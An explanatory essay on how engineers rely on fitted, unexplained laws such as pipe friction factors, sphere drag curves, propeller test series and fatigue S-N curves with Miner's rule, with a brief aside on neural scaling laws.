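# Empirical correlations and phenomenological laws as engineering knowledge without explanation

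## What is an empirical correlation, and what does it leave unexplained?

An empirical correlation is a formula or curve fitted to measurements that predicts one quantity from others, with coefficients that nobody has derived from theory. Engineers use these formulas to estimate the drag on a ship's hull, how many times a bridge joint can be loaded before it fails, and how much heat a reactor's fuel can safely pass to its cooling water. In recent years, machine-learning researchers have fitted similar formulas to the performance of large language models. A fitted formula can stay accurate for a century without anyone knowing why, so people have to decide how far to rely on it without an explanation.

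Water pipes are one of the oldest cases. Suppose an engineer wants to bring water through 100 metres of smooth pipe, 10 centimetres across, at one metre per second. Friction will use up some of the pressure, and she must know how much before she can choose a pump or settle on a wider pipe. The standard tool is the Darcy–Weisbach equation:

h = λ × (l/d) × (u²/2g)

Here h is the head loss, the lost pressure expressed as the height of a column of water; l and d are the length and diameter of the pipe, u is the mean speed of the water, and g is the acceleration of gravity. She knows everything on the right-hand side except λ, the friction factor. She reads λ from a chart, usually the one that the American engineer Lewis Moody published in 1944. It plots the friction factor against the Reynolds number, a dimensionless group (a combination of quantities whose units cancel) equal to speed times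 diameter divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. At her pipe's Reynolds number of about 100,000, the chart gives a λ of about 0.018, so she will lose about 0.9 metres of head.

That 0.018 comes from measurement. The turbulent part of the chart follows the Colebrook equation, which Penn State's teaching sheet *Fully Developed Pipe Flow Equations* lists as empirical. Moody put the accuracy at about 5 per cent for smooth pipes and 10 per cent for rough ones. The Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of a viscous fluid date from the first half of the nineteenth century, but nobody has derived the friction factor of a turbulent pipe from them. Computers can solve the equations numerically for one pipe at one speed, but this doesn't give a general formula. Michael Eckert's history *Pipe flow* (2020) mentions a 2008 simulation that needed 630 million grid points to reach a Reynolds number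 of 44,000.

A mathematical advance in September 2026 has not helped engineers. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that an initially smooth flow can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof but have learned very little from its 166 pages. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence, but this is still a hope.

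### Terms

Between 1911 and 1913 the German engineer Heinrich Blasius published a friction formula for smooth pipes. His main source, as Eckert recounts, was a set of several hundred experiments by two Americans, Augustus Saph and Ernst Schoder. With Re for the Reynolds number, the formula is

λ = 0.3164 / Re^(1/4)

and it is an empirical correlation in the full sense: the number 0.3164 and the fourth root both come from the data. Put it into the Darcy–Weisbach equation and the head loss grows as the speed to the power 1.75. That statement is a phenomenological law, a law that states how observed quantities vary together without saying what produces the pattern. (The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks such laws describe real things more truthfully than fundamental equations do.)

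A mechanism is the set of parts and processes that produce a regularity and would explain it. In a turbulent pipe, the mechanism is eddies that mix slow water from the wall with fast water from the middle. Hydraulic engineers have long known this in outline, and Reinhard Woltmann described eddying near the wall in 1791. The friction was unexplained in the sense that nobody could derive 0.3164 from the eddies. When a colleague asked the physicist Ludwig Prandtl for such a derivation in 1923, Prandtl answered that whoever found it would become famous.

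Interpolation means using a fitted law within the range of the data, such as applying Blasius's formula at a Reynolds number of 50,000 when measurements exist on both sides. Extrapolation means using it outside that range, such as at ten million. There the formula gives a friction factor roughly 30 per cent below that of the logarithmic formula that later replaced it, although the two agree to about one per cent at 100,000. This is a small example of a general problem that the philosopher Peter Lipton describes in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Philosophy of Engineering* (2010): any body of data is compatible with many theories that contradict one another, most of which nobody has thought of.

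A regime is a range of conditions in which the same processes dominate, so that one law can hold. Water moving slowly through a pipe flows in smooth parallel layers, which is called laminar flow. As it speeds up, it breaks into eddies and becomes turbulent. Blasius placed the change at Reynolds numbers between 2,000 and 3,000. The friction factor for laminar flow is 64/Re, and if the engineer had used that formula, she would have predicted a loss of 3 centimetres instead of 90. The formula is correct for laminar flow and far better founded than the one behind her chart, but the flow in her pipe was turbulent.

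### How much of a formula has an explanation

Explanation comes in degrees, and the pipe formulas in Eckert's history cover nearly the whole range.

Charles Bossut, who published measurements from the water supply of Mézières in 1771, offered no formula at all. He printed tables, and a reader looked for the entry closest to his own pipe. Pierre du Buat then turned the available data into an equation for the speed of the water:

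u = 297(√r − 0.1) / (√b − ln√(b + 1.6)) − 0.3(√r − 0.1)

where r is the cross-section of the pipe divided by its wetted perimeter and b is the length of the pipe divided by the height of the reservoir that feeds it. Du Buat did have ideas about friction (he imagined a kind of gearing between the molecules), but it is hard to see how they could yield 297 or 1.6. Woltmann, who otherwise admired the book, complained that du Buat had altered his formula until it matched every trial.

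This is close to a pure curve fit, and engineers still make them. Morrison (2013), in *Data Correlation for Friction Factor in Smooth Pipes*, gives one formula for laminar and turbulent flow together:

f = 0.0076 (3170/Re)^0.165 / (1 + (3170/Re)^7) + 16/Re

Her f is a quarter of λ, so the last term is the laminar law again, which has a derivation, while the rest of the formula is fitted. The seventh power makes the turbulent term vanish at low Reynolds numbers, but it doesn't correspond to any process in the water. The formula agrees with Blasius to within half a per cent at the engineer's Reynolds number, so a formula with arbitrary parts can evidently still give the right number.

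Other formulas take their form from physics and their coefficients from measurement. In 1804 Gaspard de Prony, director of the French school of bridges and roads, adopted Charles Coulomb's view that two forces resist moving water. One arises between the molecules of the fluid and is proportional to the speed, and the other comes from irregularities in the wall and is proportional to the square of the speed. Prony therefore wrote the resistance as au + bu², where u is the speed, and calculated a and b from 51 experiments. Blasius could also argue from physics that λ in a smooth pipe depends only on the Reynolds number, but he needed data to find out how.

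The logarithmic formula that replaced his has a better claim to an explanation. Around 1930 Prandtl and his rival Theodore von Kármán arrived at

1/√λ = A + B log(Re√λ)

from assumptions about how eddies exchange momentum across the flow, with A and B taken from new experiments by Prandtl's former student Johann Nikuradse. The assumptions were educated guesses, and they could not hold everywhere. The matching formula for the speed of the water breaks down at the wall, so Nikuradse left out a thin layer there in which the flow is laminar. Boon (2008), in *Diagrammatic Models in the Engineering Sciences*, takes Prandtl's way of joining theory to measurement as a model of good practice. She argues that engineering scientists rely first on knowledge of mechanisms, and that they divide a flow into regions with distinct physical behaviour before they write any equation for it. That fits the logarithmic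 law well. It fits du Buat rather badly. And the constants remained open to revision: in the 1990s experimenters at Princeton went to Reynolds numbers ten times higher than Nikuradse's and proposed different ones.

The law for laminar flow in tubes began as an empirical correlation like the others and was later derived from theory. Gotthilf Hagen found it in 1839 by running water through tubes a few millimetres wide, and Jean Poiseuille found it independently. Theorists then showed that it follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, and by 1860 Hermann von Helmholtz and a co-author could call flow in very narrow tubes the only experiment for which the complete theory existed. The derivation did not change the formula's accuracy, but it let people say which assumptions the formula depends on.

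One of those assumptions is that the flow is laminar, and the explanation does not cover when that holds. Theorists in the 1920s tried to calculate the Reynolds number at which laminar pipe flow becomes unstable and found no limit. Experimenters did find limits, but their values differed. Ludwig Schiller kept the flow laminar up to 9,600 by carefully shaping the inlet. Werner Pfenninger later reached 100,000, the Reynolds number of the engineer's pipe, by setting up his tube in a bomb shelter, away from disturbances. George Stokes's formula for the speed of a sphere sinking through a viscous fluid is also a derived law, and Physics Today's *Worlds of Flow* points out that his method helped only with laminar flow. Engineers know from measurement where even the best-explained laws in the subject stop applying.

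### Hydraulics and hydrodynamics

Eighteenth-century mathematicians such as Leonhard Euler had an elegant theory of ideal fluids, which have no friction, but friction in real pipes is large. Pierre Couplet, who reported to the Paris academy in 1732 on the conduits at Versailles, calculated that in one of them friction had held back about thirty times as much water as came out. The problem was worse with air. Eckert retells the story of the ironmaster John Wilkinson, who had no formula for predicting the loss when he built a water-driven blowing engine and laid an iron pipe to a furnace 5,000 feet away. No air reached the furnace. Wilkinson suspected a blockage and had a cat put into the pipe, but it walked out at the far end, which showed that the pipe was clear.

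Theory and practice diverged even on the flow of water from a hole in a tank. Ideal-fluid theory gives the speed of the jet as √(2gh), where h is now the depth of the hole below the surface, and measurements agree within a few per cent. But multiplying this speed by the area of the hole gives far too large a discharge, because the jet narrows as it leaves. For a sharp-edged round hole, the actual discharge is roughly 0.6 of the prediction. Engineers measured such coefficients for many shapes of opening. William Whewell, the historian of science, wrote in 1858 that mathematicians still could not treat moving fluids without some arbitrary steps. Eckert's *The efflux problem* (2023) traces how hydraulics then became an engineering science and hydrodynamics a theoretical one out of touch with applications, until by the twentieth century their textbooks had almost nothing in common on outflow.

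Engineers wanted a formula they could easily use in design. In 1801 Johann Eytelwein, a Prussian building official, published a pipe formula that fitted the data less well than du Buat's, but that a builder could rearrange to find the width of pipe he needed. For example, Eytelwein calculated that a pipe 100 feet long with a head of 5 feet must be 0.341 feet wide, or about 11 centimetres, to deliver half a cubic foot of water per second. Du Buat's equation was too complicated to be used much for such calculations.

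Philipp Forchheimer, of the Technical University in Graz, later stated the principle in an encyclopaedia of mathematics. He wrote that a physicist chooses his problems, while practical need forces an engineer's problems on him, and that a theoretically unsatisfactory solution is "still better than none at all", provided that it proves useful within the limits in which engineers actually apply it.

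Tomar (2026), *Engineering Theories Within Carnapian Received View*, quotes the remark from *The efflux problem* and tries to say formally how engineering theories differ from scientific ones. Tomar starts from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between empirical laws, which cover observable facts such as the expansion of a heated metal rod, and theoretical laws, such as those of atomic theory, which explain the empirical laws. When engineers' laws for turbulence and outflow are added to a theory of fluids and all the empirical laws that follow from it, they introduce terms, such as empirical coefficients, that people can measure but that no rule connects to the concepts of the theory. Tomar proposes this extra vocabulary as the mark of an engineering theory. The added laws make the combined theory logically stronger, since it now excludes more possible states of the world. But each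 added law excludes only its own counterexamples, so the combined theory is no more unified and the new laws remain unexplained.

This preprint, an updated paper from a master's course, claims to have proved that engineering knowledge has an architecture of its own, but its argument is too weak to prove that. The friction factor fits the criterion poorly. Pressure, density and speed define it, and hydrodynamics interprets all of them, but its value lacks a derivation. Scientists use such laws too. Johann Balmer published a formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen in 1885, and physicists used it for 28 years before Niels Bohr explained it. Hagen's laminar law started on the engineering side of Tomar's division and moved to the scientific side within about two decades. The criterion seems to identify a stage that some laws leave and others never do. These objections don't undermine Carnap's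 distinction between having a law and having an explanation of it.

### Terms from machine learning

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss from its number of parameters, its training data or its training compute. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, often many billions of them, and are distinct from the few coefficients in a fitted law. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Besides measuring loss, researchers test models on downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code.

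## How do engineers find a law they cannot derive?

Many engineering correlations start with dimensional analysis, which uses the units of the quantities in a problem to reduce the number of variables an experimenter has to change. Blasius, for example, could argue from physics that the friction factor of a smooth pipe depends only on the Reynolds number, so he had a single curve to fit. Dimensional analysis does not help much with the shape of a designed object such as a propeller. For shape, engineers rely on parameter variation, in which they build a family of designs that differ in a few chosen features and test each one.

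### Dimensional analysis

Suppose an engineer wants to know the force F that a stream exerts on a smooth sphere. She expects it to depend on the fluid's density ρ, speed V and viscosity μ (its resistance to shearing), and on the sphere's diameter D. Trying ten values of each variable in every combination would take 10,000 tests. She would also need fluids that differ in density but not in viscosity, and finding them might take longer than the tests.

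In 1914 the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published a general method for reducing the number of variables in a problem. His pi theorem, named for the symbol Π he used for dimensionless groups, applies to any equation that holds in every consistent system of units. If the equation relates n quantities whose units involve k independent dimensions, it is equivalent to an equation between n − k dimensionless groups. The sphere problem has five quantities, including the force, and three dimensions (mass, length and time), so it reduces to two groups.

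She can find them by using ρ, V and D to cancel the units of the other two quantities. Force has the dimensions mass × length / time². Of her three tools only density contains mass, so she needs ρ once, and only speed contains time, so she needs V². The product ρV² is still short of a force by a length squared, and D² supplies it. The first group is therefore F/(ρV²D²). The same steps for viscosity give ρVD/μ, which is the Reynolds number again, since the kinematic viscosity in the pipe formula is μ/ρ. Engineers by convention divide the force by ½ρV² and by the frontal area of the sphere, which changes the first group only by a constant factor. The result is the drag coefficient:

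C = F / (½ρV² × πD²/4)

So C depends on Re alone, and the 10,000 tests have become one curve. The theorem doesn't supply the curve. But ten or twenty measurements will trace a good stretch of it, and she can make them all in one tank of water by changing nothing but the speed. (Philosophers disagree about whether an argument of this kind explains anything.)

The same reduction justifies tests on models. Two smooth spheres at the same Reynolds number have the same drag coefficient, whatever their size or the fluid, and engineers call the two flows similar. A 3-centimetre ball in water moving at one metre per second and a 30-centimetre ball in air moving at 1.5 metres per second both have a Reynolds number of about 30,000. An engineer who measures a drag of 0.17 newtons on the small ball can therefore predict the drag on the large one without a formula for the drag coefficient. She multiplies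 her measurement by the ratio of ρV²D² for the large ball to that for the small one, about 0.27, and gets about 0.045 newtons.

### The drag curve of a sphere

At the slow end of the curve, theory does supply a formula. Stokes derived the force on a slowly moving sphere as 3πμDV, which in dimensionless form is C = 24/Re. It is accurate only when the Reynolds number is well below 1, as for fine silt settling in a pond, because Stokes neglected the inertia of the fluid. In 1933 Ludwig Schiller and his colleague Naumann published a correction that they had fitted to measurements:

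C = (24/Re)(1 + 0.15 Re^0.687)

The factor 24/Re comes from Stokes's law, and the numbers 0.15 and 0.687 come from the data. Schiller and Naumann's range ended at a Reynolds number of about 800, but handbooks usually give the limit as 1,000. The table compares both formulas with rounded values from the standard handbook curve for smooth spheres.

| Reynolds number | Stokes | Schiller–Naumann | Measured |
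|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 27.6 | about 27 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.2 | about 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.09 | about 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.44 | about 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.20 | about 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.00024 | 0.10 | nearly 0.5 |

Up to 1,000 the fitted formula is never far out. Beyond that the measured curve flattens, and C stays between about 0.4 and 0.5 over more than two powers of ten. The formula has no such plateau. At high Reynolds numbers the 1 in the bracket hardly matters, and C goes on shrinking roughly as Re^(−0.31). Consider a 15-centimetre ball in a wind of 10 metres per second, which has a Reynolds number of 100,000. The formula gives

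C = 0.00024 × (1 + 0.15 × 2,723) ≈ 0.10

and a force of about 0.1 newtons, while the real force is about 0.5. Someone who has the formula without its application domain, the range in which it may be used, gets no warning. The arithmetic works just as smoothly as before.

Flow-simulation programs commonly avoid this by switching to a constant C of 0.44 above a Reynolds number of 1,000. That constant is also empirical, and it too has a limit. Near 300,000, the drag coefficient of a smooth sphere drops suddenly to about 0.1, so a sphere at a Reynolds number of 400,000 can have less drag than the same sphere at half the speed.

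The drop in drag is caused by a change in the boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed fluid next to the surface. Before the drop, the layer is laminar and separates from the sphere near its widest point, leaving a broad, low-pressure wake. When the layer becomes turbulent, it stays attached further round the sphere, and the wake narrows. Prandtl demonstrated this in 1914 by fastening a thin wire hoop around the front of a sphere. The wire made the layer turbulent, and the drag fell at a speed where it would otherwise have stayed high. Dimples on a golf ball also reduce drag by making the layer turbulent.

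Prandtl's wire is a problem for the argument from units. A sphere with a wire and a sphere without one can have the same Reynolds number but quite different drag coefficients, so C does not depend on Re alone. The list of variables left out the roughness of the surface. If an engineer adds the roughness height, she gets a third group, that height divided by D, and her single curve becomes a family of curves. But dimensional analysis cannot reveal a variable missing from the list, because the units of the others usually balance without it. Measurement may not reveal it either. If she tests one polished sphere in one calm tunnel, every point will fall on a single curve, because the variable she omitted never changed.

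### Varying the shape of a propeller

Dimensional analysis only partly determines the law for a propeller's thrust. Suppose that, for a given shape of propeller, the thrust T depends on the air density ρ, the flight speed V, the revolutions per second n and the diameter D. These five quantities involve three dimensions, so they form two independent dimensionless groups. The thrust coefficient T/(ρn²D⁴) is then a function of V/nD, the distance the aeroplane advances per turn, measured in propeller diameters. Every other shape has its own function. Dimensional analysis does little to simplify the effect of shape, because most of the features that describe it are already ratios, such as the width of a blade relative to its length, and have no units left to cancel.

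John Smeaton used parameter variation on waterwheels and windmills in the eighteenth century, before aeroplanes existed. *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)* distinguishes three aims in his work: finding the best design, testing hypotheses, and arriving at maxims (general rules for other builders). Aeronautical engineers had another reason to work with families of small models. D. W. Taylor, the secretary of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), pointed out that free-flight tests were difficult and that mistakes could kill people.

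The best-known example began at Stanford University in 1916, when William Durand and Everett Lesley built a wind tunnel under a $4,000 contract with NACA. They tested 125 propellers over the next ten years, according to Painter's *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (2023). In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, Durand wanted design coefficients from models "distributed with some regularity" across the range of designs, and results that could later be compared with full-sized propellers in flight. The first 48 models, each 3 feet across, covered every combination of three pitch ratios, two ways of distributing the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines (straight and curved like a sabre) and two cross-sections. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through air like a screw through wood, and the pitch ratio is that distance divided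 by the diameter.

The tunnel drew air past the propeller at 20 to 40 miles per hour. A beam scale measured the thrust. To allow the torque to be measured, the motor drove the shaft through a coiled spring with a disk on each side, and each disk carried an electrical contact. When both contacts passed their brushes at the same instant, the operator heard a click in a telephone receiver. Under load the spring twisted and the click stopped, so he turned one brush until he heard it again and determined the torque from the angle he had turned the brush.

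Durand and Lesley (1919), in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, added 16 models with new outlines, a higher pitch ratio of 1.1 and a third cross-section. They also found that the zero reading of the torque apparatus had drifted slightly with time in the earlier work, so Lesley retested the 1917 models. Efficiency is the useful power, thrust times flight speed, divided by the power that the propeller absorbs. For some of the models, the maximum efficiency had been wrong by 1 to 3 per cent. The figure for Propeller 1 went from 0.765 to 0.785.

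Two of their results bear on how far engineers could trust the method. At a fixed V/nD, the coefficients did not change with wind speed, as the dimensional argument requires if viscosity has little effect in that range. The third cross-section, whose driving face had a curvature halfway between those of the other two, generally produced thrust and power between theirs. This was a small but direct test of interpolation. A grid with two or three values of each feature is useful only if performance changes smoothly between them, which dimensional analysis cannot guarantee.

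A designer could also use the tables to choose a propeller. An aeroplane that flies at 100 miles per hour with an 8-foot-2-inch propeller turning 1,800 times a minute has a V/nD of about 0.60. At that value, the retested propellers 1, 5 and 9, which differ only in pitch, have efficiencies of 73.0, 74.5 and 59.0 per cent, from the highest pitch to the lowest, so the designer would choose propeller 5. If the aeroplane is faster and V/nD is 0.80, propeller 1 reaches 78.6 per cent and propeller 5 only 66.6. The designer can make this choice without explaining how air moves around a blade. Engineers used the catalogue for many years, as Painter reports, and it became more valuable after the 1930s, when propellers could change pitch in flight.

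### Comparison with flight and with theory

To test whether the models predicted the performance of real propellers, Lesley took five full-size wooden propellers to the NACA laboratory at Langley Field in the summer of 1924. A Vought VE-7 biplane flew with them there, while Durand measured scale models at Stanford with a model of the aeroplane's central part behind them. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) describes how they calculated the thrust in flight, which they could not measure directly. The pilot first glided with the propeller giving almost no thrust, so they could calculate the aeroplane's drag from its weight and angle of descent. At full throttle, the thrust equalled the drag plus the part of the weight that acted along the flight path.

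Thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than in the model tests, but efficiency depends on their ratio, so the differences largely cancelled and the efficiencies were close. A designer who worked from the models would probably have picked the right propeller but underestimated the power it absorbed. Durand and Lesley thought the gap too consistent to be experimental error, but it is hard to be so sure. An error of half a degree in the flight path, which they allowed for, could shift the thrust by up to 4 per cent, and the engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power between calibrations. A few model tests, made too late for proper inclusion, also pointed to closer agreement.

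A second series of flights, reported in Crowley and Mixson's *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight* (1928), gave a different result. It used another VE-7 engine and five propellers, one of them a duplicate from the first series. The propellers were consistently less efficient than the models, and Crowley and Mixson thought the probable cause was the higher speed of the full-size blade tips.

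Some arithmetic makes this plausible. The tips of the 8-foot-2-inch propeller in the example above move at about 770 feet per second, roughly 70 per cent of the speed of sound. The tips of a 3-foot model at the same V/nD move only half as fast in the 50-mile-per-hour wind with which the 1918 tests began. Air's compressibility matters near the speed of sound, but the list that led to V/nD omitted that speed. Matching the full-size propeller's tip speed would need a tunnel wind of 100 miles per hour. Matching its Reynolds number would need about 270, which would make the model's tips supersonic, so no single model test in ordinary air can match both.

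Crowley and Mixson also had trouble with stiffness. Their blades deflected under load, so the pitch in flight differed from the pitch measured on the ground, and they concluded that accurate comparisons would need the pitch angle in operation. Their drag measurements also disagreed with those of the first series, even though the aeroplane was the same. It had new fabric, but the difference was larger than they had expected from that. These flights can establish agreement to within several per cent, but not much closer.

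The alternative to all this testing was to calculate a propeller's performance. Blade theory treats a propeller blade as a row of short wing sections, each moving along a helix, and adds up their lift and drag. Durand and Lesley tried it on 80 of their models in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*. They needed lift and drag data for 48 wing sections, which the California Institute of Technology tested in a wind tunnel, so even the theoretical answer depended on measurements. They left out several corrections, including those for the air's acceleration ahead of the propeller and for interference between the blades, because no generally accepted theory gave their size. They hoped the errors would follow a pattern, because one simple empirical adjustment could then have corrected the theory.

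The errors had some pattern, with calculated power usually too low for narrow blades and too high for wide ones. But of 300 calculated power coefficients in the normal working range, 153 were too low, 147 were too high and only 44 came within 2 per cent of the measured value. The average error was 7.6 per cent in the power coefficient and 3.2 percentage points in efficiency. Durand and Lesley judged the errors "too capriciously distributed" for anything beyond rough estimates and comparisons. The average error is about the same size as the gap between models and flight in their own later tests. That gap was always in the same direction, so an engineer can allow for it, but she can't allow for an error whose sign changes from one propeller to the next. However, the later tests covered only five propellers, and Crowley and Mixson's results make the constant direction less certain.

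Historians paid little attention to this work until Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer at Stanford, made it a case study in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He concluded that parameter variation lets engineers proceed without an adequate theory, because they can measure how performance depends on the features they control and design from the results. The Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti* adds that he regarded such knowledge as quite different from the theoretical insight that scientific research produces.

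That seems right about the propellers, as long as "absence" doesn't suggest that theory played no part. Durand and Lesley had the dimensional argument and a blade theory good enough for rough comparisons. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, another NACA report, also used their data to check the usual physical explanation of how propellers work. Its main finding was another regularity. Over the range that matters in flight, the speed of the air behind the propeller rises in a straight line with the speed of the blade tips when the speeds are plotted as multiples of the flight speed.

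Vincenti had experience of theories that were available but unreliable. In the late 1940s he tested a family of 19 wings in one of the first large American supersonic wind tunnels. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes two of them, triangular wings that differed only in the position of their thickest point. A new theory, which treated air as having no friction, predicted lower drag for the wing whose thickest point was further forward. The measurements showed the opposite. To find out why, his team coated the wings with a mainly glycerin mixture, ran the tunnel until the areas under turbulent flow had dried, and dusted the wings with talcum powder, which stuck where the surface was still wet. The boundary layer was laminar over about three quarters of one wing but only about a quarter of the wing with the predicted lower drag.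 A turbulent layer causes more friction on these thin wings, and the extra friction had cancelled the predicted reduction in drag.

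## How can a structure be designed safely from a fatigue curve?

A mistake about metal fatigue can bring down a bridge. Fatigue is the formation and growth of cracks in a part whose load keeps changing, and it can break metal at a stress that the same metal would easily withstand once. It is also hard to predict, since one of two specimens that look identical may last ten times as long as the other. Engineers can still design bridges, cranes and axles safely from curves fitted to fatigue tests because they don't rely on the curves alone.

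### From broken axles to a curve

In 1842 a locomotive axle broke near Versailles, and almost 60 people died. According to Smith and Hillmansen (2004), in *A brief historical overview of the fatigue of railway axles*, the early axle accidents prompted research that led to a "phenomenological understanding" of fatigue. Much of it came from August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway. *An analytical relation between Weibull's and Basquin's laws* (D'Antuono, 2019) describes his reasoning in its opening history. Using gauges he had developed, Wöhler measured how far axles bent during 22,000 kilometres of service. He expected the bearings to wear out after 200,000 miles, so an axle had only to survive 200,000 bendings of the size he had measured. He must have been counting only the severe ones, since a wheel one metre across turns about 500 times in a mile. He also held that a railway should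 replace an axle once a flaw was 20 millimetres deep.

To make a stress-life curve, or S-N curve, an engineer prepares a batch of specimens that are as nearly identical as possible. She loads one back and forth between two fixed stresses until it breaks, and counts the cycles. The difference between the two stresses is the stress range. After breaking several specimens at that range she moves on to a lower one, and finally she plots stress (S) against the number of cycles (N) and draws a line through the points. Wöhler only printed tables. In 1910 Basquin plotted many engineers' results, including Wöhler's, on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, which amounts to a power law:

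S = b × N^a

Here a is negative, and both a and b depend on the material. For a generic steel, D'Antuono sets b to 1,796 megapascals (MPa, or newtons per square millimetre) and a to −0.1. This steel lasts about 58,000 cycles at a stress of 600 MPa and about 166,000 at 540 MPa, so reducing the stress by 10 per cent nearly triples its life.

Physicists have built models that reproduce Basquin's law, but they haven't explained its exponent. In *Universality behind Basquin's law of fatigue*, Kun, Carmona and colleagues (2008) modelled a bundle of fibres, each of which accumulates damage at a rate proportional to its load raised to some power γ. When a fibre breaks, the others share its load. The life of the whole bundle then follows Basquin's law with the same exponent, γ. This shows how a rule for small parts can carry over to a whole specimen, but it doesn't explain why γ should be about 10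 for D'Antuono's steel. Kun and colleagues checked the model against asphalt rather than metal.

The points on an S-N plot scatter around the line because small defects, slight differences in shape and variations within the metal all change how long a specimen lasts. The scatter usually grows as the stress falls. *Ultrasonic Fatigue Testing of Structural Steel S275JR+AR* reports five specimens that lasted about ten times as long as the main group. If an engineer designed for the average life, about half of the parts would therefore break too early.

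### A rule for welded joints

European designers take their curves from a code. CEN's *Eurocode 3* (2005) sorts structural details into categories, each named after the stress range in megapascals that the detail should survive for 2 million cycles. Category 71, for example, includes a girder with a steel plate 50 to 80 millimetres long welded onto it lengthwise. For most welded details the curve has a slope of 3, which means that life falls with the cube of the stress range:

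N = 2,000,000 × (71/S)³

Suppose every heavy lorry crossing a bridge causes a stress range of 80 MPa at this joint. The formula gives a life of about 1.4 million cycles, or 38 years at 100 lorries a day. If the designer thickens the girder enough to lower the stress range by 10 per cent, to 72 MPa, the joint's life rises by 37 per cent, to about 1.9 million cycles.

The weld greatly shortens fatigue life. At 250 MPa, New Steel Construction (2018) calculates a life of 524,300 cycles for plain rolled plate in category 160, while the same formula gives only about 46,000 for the category 71 joint. Bartsch, Drebenstedt and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of fatigue test data to reassess EN 1993-1-9 detail categories*, found no sign that the strength of the steel affects the fatigue strength of such attachments.

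The 71 is deliberately lower than the average test result. Bartsch and colleagues describe how an engineer can calculate such a characteristic value. She fits a line through the tests with the slope fixed at 3, finds the standard deviation s of log N around it, and then shifts the line towards shorter lives by k × s, where k is larger when she has fewer tests. A typical value of s for welded joints is 0.2, which means that about two thirds of the specimens last within a factor of 1.6 of the average. With that value and ten tests, k is 1.92 and she must divide the average life by 2.4. With three tests, k is 3.37 and the divisor is 4.7. With an unlimited number of tests, the divisor would still be 2.1.

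CEN asks for at least ten tests and 75 per cent confidence that 95 per cent of joints will survive, while nuclear regulators often demand 95 per cent confidence for a similar statement. When test results for a detail don't follow the standard curve, the code puts that detail one category lower than its strength at 2 million cycles would justify.

The data behind fatigue curves are uneven. Bartsch and colleagues assembled about 22,000 test results from more than 400 publications and found missing weld details, differing definitions of failure, and some tests that earlier evaluators seemed to have assigned to the wrong joint. Their recalculated strengths were often higher than the code's, and a code value that is too low wastes steel but doesn't endanger anyone. For one kind of manual weld, they got 119 MPa instead of 100, although from only 39 tests.

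One joint in twenty is still a lot of failures, so the designer also divides the strength by a partial factor. CEN recommends 1.00 if inspectors will look for cracks and a failure would have minor consequences, and 1.35 if nobody will inspect and the consequences would be serious. Because life falls with the cube of stress, a factor of 1.35 divides the joint's permitted life by 2.5, from 1.4 million cycles to 570,000. If log N had a normal distribution with an s of 0.2, about one joint in 6,000 would fail before that, but nobody has tested 6,000 of these joints. In an older edition of its practice for fatigue data, ASTM, the American standards body, advises against estimating lives below about the fifth percentile, because the true distribution is unknown, and against extending an S-N curve beyond the stresses tested. The 1.35 is therefore better understood as an engineering judgement than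 as the result of a probability calculation.

### Mixed loads and Miner's rule

Real traffic mixes light and heavy vehicles, whereas most S-N tests use one stress range throughout. To get from one to the other, engineers use a rule that Palmgren proposed in 1924 and Miner in 1945. If a joint would last N₁ cycles at one stress range, then n₁ cycles at that range use up the fraction n₁/N₁ of its life. The fractions add up, and the joint fails when

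n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + … = 1

For the category 71 joint, 200,000 cycles at 100 MPa use up 0.28 of its life, 400,000 at 80 MPa use up 0.29, and a million at 60 MPa use up 0.30. The sum is 0.87, which is less than 1, so the joint passes.

Nobody has derived this rule from what happens in the metal. It follows if each cycle does the same share of damage whatever came before it, but experiments contradict that assumption. A single high load can stretch the metal at the tip of a crack and leave it in compression, which slows the crack's later growth. In smooth specimens, high loads followed by low ones often cause failure at a sum below 1, while the reverse order often causes it at a sum above 1. Miner's own tests gave sums at failure between about 0.6 and 1.45. Later experimenters have reported sums from 0.18 to 23, though most lie between 0.5 and 2.

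A designer can allow for the usual factor-of-two error in calculated life by using some extra steel. With a slope of 3, lowering the stress by about a fifth doubles the calculated life. The code also requires her to assume loads at the upper end of what engineers have measured. No simple alternative has replaced the rule, and JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) shows that it appears again in the new European code for aluminium structures, where the slope of the S-N curve ranges from 3.4 to 7 depending on the family of details.

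### Crack growth, inspection and full-scale tests

The slope of 3 has a partial explanation. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris proposed a law for the growth of an existing crack:

da/dN = C × (ΔK)^m

The left-hand side is the growth of the crack, whose length is a, in one cycle. ΔK measures how strongly the load pulls on the crack's tip, and equals Y × S × √(πa), where S is again the stress range and Y depends on the shape of the part. For structural steels m is about 3. A weld usually contains tiny flaws from the start, so most of a welded joint's life consists of crack growth. To find that life, an engineer adds up the cycles needed for each small increase in length:

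N = ∫ da / (C × (Y × S × √(πa))³)

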